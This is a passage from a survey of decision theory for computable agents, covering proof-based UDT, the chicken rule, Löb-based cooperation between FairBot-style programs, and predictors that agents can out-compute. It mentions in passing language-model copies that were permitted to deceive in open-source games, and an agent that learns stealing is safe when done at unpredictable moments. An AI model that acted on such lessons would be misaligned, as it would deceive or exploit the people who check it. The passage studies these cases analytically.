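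In this example, PA harmlessly proves what the agent will do. *Third-person counterfactuals* notes that this version of UDT has no explicit chicken rule. PA therefore also proves the bogus claim that action 2 yields 10, but the agent has already found the best payoff by then. Soares and Fallenstein state the general result that, under their own algorithm, either the agent gets the best payoff on its list or there is no action that PA can prove the agent won't take. So proof-based UDT requires less ignorance than the oracle model suggests, because the agent can know its choice in advance if that choice gets it the best payoff on the list.

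### When the proven payoff is wrong

The guarantee covers only an agent that evaluates its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein apply their algorithm to a program that always returns "Low", in a world where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. PA proves that the program doesn't return Medium, and therefore also proves that returning Medium would yield 3. If the algorithm checks Medium before High, it names Medium as the program's best option. The program doesn't use the proof, so it can't expose the error by returning Medium. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent.

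A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggests filtering out bogus conditionals by rejecting "if P, then Q" when there is a shorter proof that P is false or that Q is true. Slepnev replies that he could defeat this test by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case that is harder to dismiss as a trick. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it pays 10. If PA did prove this, it could also prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

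This reasoning can also be carried out in PA, which therefore proves that if the agent took action 1, PA would be inconsistent and the payoff would be 0. Since PA is consistent, it seems obvious that action 1 would have given a payoff of 10 without making PA inconsistent. But PA can't prove that the agent won't take action 1, so the filter can't find a shorter proof of that. Proof-based UDT gives precise answers to counterpossible questions, but here the answer looks wrong.

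### Self-prediction in EDT and CDT

EDT can't put a value on the $10 for an agent that is certain to take the $5. If the agent is slightly uncertain, EDT can calculate a value, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take its best action only if cosmic rays had damaged it. If the damage costs $1,000 to repair, taking the $10 would be evidence of a net loss of $990. An agent that follows EDT therefore takes the $5, and this choice supports its low estimate of the $10.

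Demski and Garrabrant consider making the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. One way is to have it do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do, which is a chicken rule for probabilities. Over many rounds it would learn that taking the $10 bill gets it $10. But in other problems it could learn the wrong lesson. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. It might get away with a theft at a random, unpredictable moment and learn that stealing is safe, even though the interviewer would reject an agent whose policy was to steal.

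A follower of CDT can value the $10 correctly even if she is certain to take the $5, because the do operator overwrites her action. Self-prediction causes a different problem in Death in Damascus, the case Soares and Levinstein named their paper after. A man can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city it predicted he would choose. Once he is confident that he will go to one city, he expects Death to be there, and CDT recommends the other.

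The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent can't know what it will do while it is still deciding. Someone who is deliberating treats her options as open, he argued, so she can't assign probabilities to what she will choose. James Joyce replied in 2002 that people can have beliefs about their own choices while they deliberate, and that CDT doesn't need those beliefs to rate the options. The chicken rule enforces something like Levi's view by preventing S from proving what the agent will do. But the provability-logic agent takes the better action even though PA proves in advance that it will. Levi could answer that the agent never looks up this theorem before it chooses.

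## How can two programs predict each other without running forever?

The most direct way to forecast a program is to run it. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, and each receives the other's source code. As before, a player gets 3 for exploiting the other, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. C stands for "cooperate" and D for "defect". A simple program copies whatever the other one does:

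```
CopyBot(opponent):
    return opponent(CopyBot)
```

This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But when CopyBot meets another CopyBot, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. Neither program is contrarian, and either "both cooperate" or "both defect" would be a correct pair of forecasts, but simulation never produces either.

### Comparing source code

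*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a game in which people choose programs to play for them. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching programs while the other player's program stays the same. The players don't need an unusual decision theory, because changing one's program changes the code that the other program reads, and a follower of CDT takes that effect into account too.

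One equilibrium uses a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to mine: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard, and its formal development to Tennenholtz. Tennenholtz also extended it well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In any game, players can reach every outcome that independent strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold her to. They do this by submitting programs that punish anyone who submits something different.

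Comparing two texts takes very little computing power. It also avoids Rice's theorem, since the comparison doesn't depend on what the programs compute. Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they all halt, but his language is not Turing-complete.

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows any Turing machine and instead reduces a program's payoff the longer it runs. The payoff is multiplied by δ^t, where t is the number of steps and δ is slightly less than 1, and a program that never halts gets nothing. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10^−12, so a billion steps would reduce the payoff by about 0.1%, and a trillion steps by about 63%. Two CopyBots would still run forever and get zero, so players have a reason to submit something else. Fortnow's equilibrium programs start by comparing source code, as CliqueBot does.

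CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects against a program that differs from it only by a comment. Its author could add a list of acceptable partners, but would have to work out in advance which programs to include.

### Looking for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) about what its opponent will do.

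```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C": return C
    otherwise: return D
```

If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev had shown in an unpublished draft. This is harder to see, since each seems to be waiting for the other. The argument works even if different people wrote the two programs in different languages. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

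1. If PA proves A, then FairBot 2 finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. PA can prove this from FairBot 2's code.
2. In the same way, PA proves that if PA proves B, then A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half. So PA proves that if PA proves "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

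Löb's theorem made an earlier agent take $5 instead of $10, but here it helps both players by leading them to cooperate. This works because FairBot cooperates if it proves that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe CUPOD, which reverses this rule and cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other even though each cooperates by default, by the same argument with the actions swapped.

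FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when it could have had 3. PrudentBot adds a second test to avoid this:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D": return C
    otherwise: return D
```

DefectBot always defects. The second test fails for an opponent that would cooperate even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

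The second test needs a stronger system than PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so the test uses PA+1, which adds that consistency as an axiom.

These are the row program's payoffs against each opponent:

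| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

FairBot as written above is not an ordinary program, as Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. Its last line applies when PA has no proof, and no program can always determine that. A program that searched through all proofs would halt against another program like it, because the proof it is looking for exists, but it would search forever against DefectBot. FairBot as written therefore needs a halting oracle, like Slepnev's agent with the chicken rule.

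### FairBots with a limited budget

The obvious repair is to limit the length of the proofs:

```
FairBot_k(opponent):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if it is a proof of "opponent(FairBot_k) = C": return C
    return D
```

This program always halts, and for a large enough k, two such programs cooperate. Most people expect them to reach their limits without finding a proof, and then defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none of whom got the right answer for the right reason at first.

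The reason is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let S be a formal system such as PA, let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and write □_n for "S has a proof of at most n characters that". Suppose S proves that, for every k,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where f(k) is a limit on length that grows fast enough with k. Then there is some threshold above which S proves p(k) for every k.

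How fast f must grow depends on how much room S needs to reason about its own proofs. There are two costs:

- A single general argument covers every k, but applying it to a particular k requires writing k down. In binary this takes about log k characters. For k = 1,000,000,000, it takes 30.
- If S has a proof n characters long, it can also prove that such a proof exists. Critch writes E(n) for the number of characters this may take.

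For every constant c, the limit f(k) must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of E(c log k). Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system. If so, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

Let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so □_k p(k) → p(k). S can prove this for every k from the program's code. Here f(k) = k, which grows much faster than the number of digits in k, so the theorem applies and the two programs cooperate whenever k is above the threshold.

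Critch extends the result to different programs with different budgets. Both budgets must be large enough, and each must allow longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer. Neither program has to be weaker than the other. Each is bounded in senses (a), (b) and (c), but mutual prediction doesn't require either to be bounded in sense (d).

A follower of CDT could object, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, that what one FairBot prints can't affect what the other prints, so either could gain by printing D. Critch replies that no program can get a payoff of 3 against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. This is close to FDT's reasoning about the twin, except that FairBot follows a policy its programmer built in and never compares the payoffs of its two actions.

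### How large is large enough?

Nobody has calculated the threshold, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding it as an open problem. Critch and colleagues use a game between CUPOD and DefectBot to show how much the budget can matter. With 10 characters, CUPOD can't write out a proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it has more than enough room for the proof, so it defects. FairBot is safer than CUPOD with a small budget because it defects when it finds no proof.

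The search takes far more computing than the budget suggests. If proofs use an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^20 possible texts of 10 characters. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. In practice, a good theorem prover would have to replace the blind search.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved the central results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They defined a formal system consisting of Peano arithmetic and two symbols for the actions, and measured each proof's length in symbols. They produced about 159,000 lines in about two months. AI agents wrote most of it, but the human researchers wrote the definitions and theorem statements.

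Their version of bounded Löb replaces Critch's assumption that E(n) is roughly proportional to n with a weaker bound, which they proved: E(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is enough because the argument only applies E to proofs whose length grows like a power of log k, and k eventually outgrows any power of log k. Two copies of FairBot_k therefore cooperate for every sufficiently large k, though the proof still doesn't say how large k must be.

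Bounded versions of PrudentBot are harder to analyze. Barasz and colleagues had written that all their theorems would hold for bounded programs with the right parameters. Duclaux and colleagues gave both of PrudentBot's searches the same limit, k, and could not determine whether two such programs cooperate. PrudentBot's second test may require a proof that another search with limit k fails. That proof must show that no contradiction can be derived in S within about k characters, and whether this can be proved in about k characters is an open problem in logic. If it can, two PrudentBots cooperate, and otherwise they defect. The same uncertainty applies when PrudentBot plays FairBot. The unbounded PrudentBot could use PA+1, but a bounded one can only use a larger limit for its second search.

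### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returns to simulation and changes one line of CopyBot:

```
RandomStopBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: return opponent(RandomStopBot)
```

The program usually called ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each may run the other, which may run the first again, but at every level there is a chance ε that the chain stops. The program at that level cooperates, and every program above it copies that, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

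The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1. For the same ε, the chance of needing 50 or more is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The programs halt with probability 1, but they aren't guaranteed to finish within any fixed number of steps. Someone with a strict deadline would have to add a default action and accept that the program would sometimes use it.

Lowering ε makes the programs slower but harder to exploit. When ε is 0.1, a program that always defects against RandomStopBot gets 3 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, which is less than the 2 it could get by cooperating. With these payoffs, defecting gives a higher average than cooperating only when ε is above one half.

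RandomStopBot doesn't have to analyse its opponent's code, which is useful when the opponent is, for example, a large neural network whose output nobody knows how to prove anything about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give this as a reason to prefer simulation to proof.

They also show that programs using this method may run forever when there are three players. A program that simulates each of its two opponents with probability 0.9 starts 1.8 simulations on average. Each of these starts another 1.8 on average, so the tenth level contains about 357 on average. Their solution is for each program to choose at random how many levels of simulation it will allow, then control the random numbers it gives to the simulated programs so that those programs allow fewer levels. If all the programs work this way, they halt with probability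 1. When the players also share a source of random numbers, they can reach essentially the same range of outcomes as with Tennenholtz's copy-matching programs, plus some outcomes that require them to coordinate their choices. Without a shared source, no simulation-based method can reproduce all of Tennenholtz's outcomes.

Programs that use proofs can cooperate with programs that use simulation. Oesterheld proves this for FairBot and RandomStopBot. If PA proves that RandomStopBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does RandomStopBot, because it either stops and cooperates or copies FairBot. So RandomStopBot cooperates if PA proves that it does, and by Löb's theorem, PA does prove it. PrudentBot must be adjusted to accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with high enough probability, because RandomStopBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. CliqueBot cooperates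 with none of these programs.

### Experiments with language models and populations of programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand and write programs for games like these. In the first test, a model read each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all meaningful names in the code with random strings. The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

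In the second test, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. The copies rewrote their programs over ten rounds, seeing the opponent's previous code and results each time, and the researchers repeated the process ten times. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, told some to avoid deception as well, and allowed others to deceive where it helped.

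The programs used their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. The models still reacted to each other's programs between rounds, but the programs mostly relied on previous moves. A program that plays tit for tat doesn't have to predict anything, so this experiment gives little evidence about whether language models would avoid the regress. One program for the coin game looked ahead at its opponent's reply. It avoided the regress by simulating a simple greedy player instead of the opponent's real code.

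Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations made up of a fixed set of eight programs, including FairBot, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every population ended in full cooperation. This result assumed one answer to the open question about proof length, which affects two of the pairings. When the researchers assumed the other answer, about 96% of populations reached full cooperation.

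They then gave each program only partial information about which of the eight it was facing. In one version, a program cooperated if it was at least 80% likely to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with. No population cooperated when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but all did at 48%. The threshold depends on the set of programs and the kind of information, but the experiment shows that programs can cooperate in this way without complete access to each other's code.

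### Opponents that try to be unpredictable

Two programs can predict each other, even if both can run any program, by reasoning about each other's code without running all of it, or by running it and stopping at random. But Wolpert's theorem rules out two devices that are always right about each other, and these methods fail when one program is built to do the opposite of the other.

For example, FairBot_k and CUPOD with the same limit turn into each other if one swaps C and D throughout their code. Duclaux and colleagues' formal system treats the two actions symmetrically, so the swap also turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. Either both programs find the proof they are looking for or neither does, so they always take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must defect while CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit. This settled one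 of the open problems listed by Critch and colleagues, at least for this formal system.

RandomStopBot has trouble predicting a contrarian program that runs its opponent once and does the opposite. Their simulations stop, and with ε at 0.1, RandomStopBot cooperates about 53% of the time and the contrarian about 47%. But the real contrarian uses different random numbers from the simulated one, so RandomStopBot's simulation matches the contrarian's actual move only about half the time.

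FairBot_k cannot predict a contrarian that runs it to the end and then does the opposite. If FairBot_k found a proof that the contrarian cooperates, it would cooperate, and the contrarian would defect, making the proof false. So if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot_k never finds such a proof. It therefore defects, and the contrarian cooperates. The contrarian has enough computing power to predict FairBot_k exactly, yet it gets 0 and FairBot_k gets 3.

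## Can more computing power leave an agent worse off?

The contrarian lost to FairBot because its programmer built it to defy forecasts. An agent that only wants money can lose to a weak predictor because the agent has enough computing power to work out the forecast before choosing. A predictor that can't run the agent's whole program may still predict how the agent will respond to the forecast.

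### Agent simulates predictor

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits this problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", to Gary Drescher, who worked on these theories on LessWrong and a related mailing list. Suppose the predictor has a budget of a million steps and the agent has a billion. Each has the other's source code, and box B is opaque. If running another program takes her 10 steps for each of its steps, she can run the whole predictor in ten million steps, which is 1% of her budget. The predictor can't run her program to the end, but it can read her instructions:

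1. Run the predictor to find out whether box B is full.
2. Calculate what each choice pays, given the answer.
3. Make the choice that pays more.

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty, so she takes both. The predictor can work through this argument in perhaps a few thousand steps, so it leaves box B empty. She then spends ten million steps discovering that box B is empty, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000, while a program that just prints "one box" gets $1,000,000.

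A less powerful agent could do better. With only a million steps, she couldn't finish running the predictor, so she wouldn't know the forecast and could reason that it probably matches her choice. Drescher argued that an agent who has deduced the forecast stops regarding it as dependent on her computation. Once she is certain that the box is empty, she stays certain whichever output she imagines returning.

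Here the agent has more computing power than her predictor, whereas she usually has less. The definition of UDT doesn't require her to have less, but her winnings may depend on it. A follower of CDT would lose the million here too, and would say that she was right to take both boxes because B was already empty. That answer is awkward for a follower of UDT, since much of the case for the theory is that its followers get the million from good predictors.

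A simple rule such as "think less" wouldn't solve the problem in general. In 2010 Wei Dai proposed two variants of Newcomb's problem, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In one, the predictor stops simulating the agent after 10^100 steps, but she can run for 10^200, so slow one-boxers get nothing, as with the earlier predictor that stopped after a million steps. In the other, she picks one of a million boxes, and each holds $1 million except the one the predictor expects her to pick. She can run for slightly more steps than the predictor and would like to use the extra steps to become hard to predict. Dai concluded that the environment can respond to many properties of a computation besides its final output.

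### A version with proofs

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* also gives a formal version, in which the agent has more computing power and the predictor has stronger axioms. The predictor searches for proofs in ZFC up to some length limit. The agent searches through all proofs in PA, first for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then for a proof that some action pays $1,000,000, and so on down.

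Because the predictor's search is limited, PA can prove what the predictor forecasts by writing out every step of that search. If the forecast is "one box", the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, so she takes both. If the forecast is "two boxes", she finds a proof that taking both pays $1,000 and no proof of anything better, so she takes both. ZFC can prove that PA proves only truths, which gives the predictor a short proof that she takes both whatever it forecasts.

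If the agent and predictor swap proof systems and limits, she takes one box. Her proofs in ZFC are now limited in length, but she can still prove that the predictor will find a proof in PA of whatever she does. She can therefore prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and she can't prove that anything pays more.

A commenter points out that in the losing case, the agent can't prove from her axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so she may be right not to trust the forecast to match her choice. This is a reasonable defence of that agent, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) replaces the proof searches with logical inductors, programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they run. A logical inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger axioms. The agent and predictor then differ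 only in computing power, and she can still work out the forecast.

She can fall into a similar trap against a predictor that is only her equal. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent occasionally tries a random action to learn what it pays. A predictor with exactly the same beliefs can't foresee these experiments, so whenever she takes both boxes as an experiment, she gets an extra $1,000 without seeming to lose anything. She learns to take both almost every time, and loses the larger prize.

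Computing power can also hurt in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* discusses a game that Soares and Fallenstein took from Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets what they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human knows that the agent can fully simulate them, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

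### Seeing the forecast

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns the forecast by looking at box B. Under a common rule, the predictor puts the million in B only if it expects her to take just B when she sees it full. Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes even when they see the million, so a good predictor leaves B empty for them.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. In the version in *UDT1.01*, the opening post of a series on bounded versions of UDT, a driver finds someone stranded in a desert and gives her a lift only if he predicts that she will pay him $10,000 once they reach town. Once she is there, paying gains her nothing more, but people who wouldn't pay never reach town.

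UDT handles both cases the same way it handles the counterfactual mugging. The agent chooses a policy for everything she might see, and uses what she sees only to determine which part of the policy to carry out. She takes one box when she sees the million, because that policy is the reason the million is there.

In Drescher's problem she learns the same fact by calculation, and nothing comes in from outside that UDT would count as an observation. Her policy says what to do for each input, with no separate entries for what she might work out while thinking. The obvious repair is to add those entries. In this table, the predictor in Drescher's problem is accurate whenever an accurate forecast is possible, and leaves the box empty if it can't decide:

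| If she learns that B is full | If she learns that B is empty | Transparent box | Drescher's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only B | Takes only B | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes only B | Takes both | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000, since either forecast would come true |
| Takes both | Takes only B | $0 | $0, since neither forecast would come true |
| Takes both | Takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

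Taking only B, whatever she learns, is the one policy that guarantees her the million in both problems. It would require her to turn down the $1,000 even if she proved that B was empty, but a good predictor never leaves B empty for someone with that policy.

Logical updatelessness means choosing a policy before doing the relevant calculations. A commenter on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* describes it as committing early in "logical time", so that even predictors with little computing power will know about the commitment. Logical time is the order in which results become known, regardless of clock time.

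An ordinary updateless agent can still consult the probabilities it started with after it learns something. *Two Major Obstacles* notes that a logical inductor doesn't provide such starting probabilities for mathematics. It becomes more accurate by computing, and nobody knows how to use its later beliefs to work out what it would sensibly have expected if it hadn't learned a particular result. The proposed fixes therefore use the beliefs the agent actually had at an early stage of its thinking.

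### UDT2 and early commitment

Dai's January 2011 proposal, UDT2, began with a prisoner's dilemma between two UDT agents. Agent A can compute for 10^100 steps, and agent B for vastly more. While working out what would follow from cooperating, B is likely to simulate A by accident, learn what A does, and defect.

Dai thought that A should turn itself into a program K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn into K within some time limit. If B then works out that A has become K, B can prove that A will defect unless B becomes K too, so B's extra knowledge now gives it a reason to cooperate.

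UDT2 generalises this by having the agent choose among programs she could become and take into account the consequences of how long she spends choosing. In Dai's sketch, her mathematical intuition runs continuously but is interrupted at regular intervals. At each interruption, she uses it to estimate how well things would go if she became each possible program at that moment. She then becomes the program with the highest estimate, which may be "think for another period and ask again".

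Suppose the first interruption in Drescher's problem comes after 10,000 steps. If the agent becomes a program that prints "one box", the predictor can see this and fill box B, but if the agent goes on thinking, the predictor will foresee that it ends up taking both boxes. A good estimate would therefore favour committing immediately. Dai thought that UDT2 solved the problem but left out the details, and he later wrote that he wasn't very happy with the theory.

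UDT2 depends on the quality of those first estimates. After 10,000 steps, the agent must understand that further thought is dangerous here, though it is useful in most problems. If she misjudges this, she either commits to something foolish or waits too long.

### Policy selection

Demski's policy selection sets in advance when the agent makes her early choice. If she has n steps, she runs a logical inductor for a much smaller number, f(n), and uses its beliefs to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the beliefs she will have after all n steps and returns an action. She still does the long calculation, but the policy she chose early determines how she uses the result.

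In the example with a billion steps, let f(n) be 10,000. The predictor has a million steps, which is enough to follow her choice of policy. When she makes that choice, she doesn't know the forecast and can still see that it depends on her policy, so she picks a policy of taking only B. Demski considers a predictor that fills box B if it is at least 95% sure that she will take only B. Against that predictor, she can take both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time, which earns her about $50 more on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, she takes only B every time.

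An agent using the same method pays in a counterfactual mugging where a hard calculation replaces the coin toss, if the calculation can't be done in f(n) steps. The agent also takes the $10 bill over the $5 bill, because it tries out policies often enough to learn what each is worth.

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick", mostly because nothing in the theory determines f. If f(n) is too small, the agent chooses her policy with beliefs that are close to nonsense. If it is too large, she already knows the forecast when she chooses. A good value depends on how fast the predictor is, which may itself take a while to work out.

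In comments on the proposal, Richard Ngo suggested adding an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early stage. Martín Soto replied that more stages would give more protection from dangerous knowledge but would also put more weight on the very earliest, silliest beliefs. Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for problems like Drescher's at the very beginning and settling them at once, and Demski answered that the agent's beliefs at that point are too poor for it to recognise them. When Paul Christiano asked how the proposal differed from UDT2, Demski said the main difference was that it could be defined precisely.

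In some cases, an agent may be unable to choose its policy early enough. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses a policy before it can tell whether it exists, it plants the flowers. But if it starts out with sense data or facts about itself, it may know that it exists before it can choose anything.

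Changing f doesn't help in another problem, Troll Bridge, if Demski's proof sketch is right. A troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as an experiment. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It therefore refuses to cross a bridge that would have been safe. A small f only delays this, because the early stage eventually finds the proof if f keeps growing. Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail, and Christiano doubted it.

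### UDT1.01

The UDT1.01 series begins with the difficulty of planning everything in advance. UDT1.1, Dai's improved version of UDT, chooses a complete policy at the start. Suppose there are ten rounds, with two possible observations and two possible actions in each. The agent could face 1,023 different situations, so she has 2^1023 (about 10^308) policies to compare. She must also know how the environment would respond to each one, and UDT1.1 doesn't explain where she gets that information.

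In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) considers only environments where small changes in the agent's behaviour have roughly proportional effects. Describing those effects takes around two million numbers in the ten-round example. The fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, reduces this to a couple of thousand by tracking only how much each action helps overall, without recording exactly how it helps in every other situation.

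That post starts from the ordinary case for thinking longer. Suppose an agent has two options and knows that one pays $100 and the other nothing. If she chooses now, she gets $50 on average, and if she first works out which is which, she gets $100. In general, the average of the best choices she would make later is at least as high as the best average available now:

E[max over actions of later value] ≥ max over actions of E[later value].

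This favours waiting only if deciding on an action now is worth no more than the value she expects to give it later. Diffractor calls this the most dubious assumption in the argument. It fails against an opponent who can see her present commitments but isn't smart enough to work out what she will do later. The predictor in Drescher's problem is close to such an opponent. A commitment to one box after 10,000 steps is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, but once she has proved that the box is empty, the same choice looks worthless.

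UDT1.01 lets the agent keep thinking by default and corrects for such cases. She uses her current beliefs to weigh ordinary effects on the future. To weigh effects that come through predictions of her, she uses the beliefs she held at the last point when she could still make a commitment and hadn't yet learned how things turned out. A further term covers the special value of having committed early. Other considerations can outweigh these corrections. In Diffractor's example, a promise she made when one life was at stake needn't bind her when the whole world is at stake.

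This looks more flexible than a single cutoff, because different calculations can have different cutoffs. But the agent has to identify the right earlier version of herself and get sensible estimates from it. Diffractor hadn't managed to use a logical inductor to supply those estimates. In December 2025, the series' page listed five of the ten planned posts, and the full algorithm was due in the eighth.

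### Which results should she use?

*Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a partial answer to how much an agent should think before choosing a policy. She should first learn everything that the predictor will hold fixed when it imagines her in other circumstances.

In one example, a counterfactual mugging, an agent gets $2 if a bit is 1 and a predictor expects that she would have paid $1 had it been 0. Before choosing, she may look at a second bit, which matches the first 75% of the time. If the predictor leaves this clue unchanged when it imagines the other outcome, being willing to pay after seeing a 1 is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. After seeing a 0, it is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so she should refuse. Looking at the clue and paying only if it is 1 therefore earns $0.625 on average, compared with $0.50 for always paying. But if the predictor changes the clue along with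 the outcome, she may do better to choose without looking.

That rule is precise if we specify what the predictor holds fixed, but for mathematical facts there may be no clear way to do so. Suppose the mugging depends on a distant digit of π, and the predictor imagines that digit being different. Two agents might know the digit equally well but have calculated it differently, one using a method too obscure for the predictor to notice and alter. The post shows that the predictor could then pay one agent and refuse the other because of details of how they think. It concludes that such problems are unfair, and that policy selection handles some of them but isn't a principled solution.

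A simpler proposal appears in the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024). An agent could be updateless about what she observes but use the results of all her own calculations. She would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. She would still take one box when she can see the million, but she would lose the million in Drescher's problem unless she found a way to commit herself beforehand. The commenter accepts such losses. Soto replies that the agent would have to commit before she had thought much, so the commitment might be a bad one, and that other agents might still exploit her use of logical information.

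In the same discussion, Yudkowsky objects to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. He says they can learn anything because they react to it as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, and this is clearly right in Drescher's problem, where knowing the forecast does no harm to an agent who takes only B anyway. But the agent must still decide which results to act on, and Soto argues that no rule for this works for every set of starting beliefs.

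This becomes a serious problem when several agents try to commit early. In the number game, writing 9 works against an opponent who waits to see it, but if both players commit to 9 before thinking about each other, both get nothing. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists these races to commit among the problems UDT has exposed, and says it is unclear how to make the obvious version of logical updatelessness work.

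### Can a limited agent approximate the ideal?

*One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* raises the more general worry that real predictors will find some programs easier to forecast than others, so an agent's success may depend more on how she thinks than on the quality of her decision theory. A commenter adds that real agents learn and revise as they go. A theory designed for agents without their limits might require something they can't achieve, and approximating it might then bring no benefit.

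The reply was that these theories are meant as ideals for limited agents to approximate, and it asked the commenter to explain what would go wrong. The commenter later dropped the concern, saying it had come from a confusion. The commenter seems to have dropped it too quickly, because Drescher's problem is a concrete example of it. An agent who applies Dai's formula can go from getting $1,000,000 to getting $1,000 when her mathematical intuition improves enough for her to deduce the forecast.

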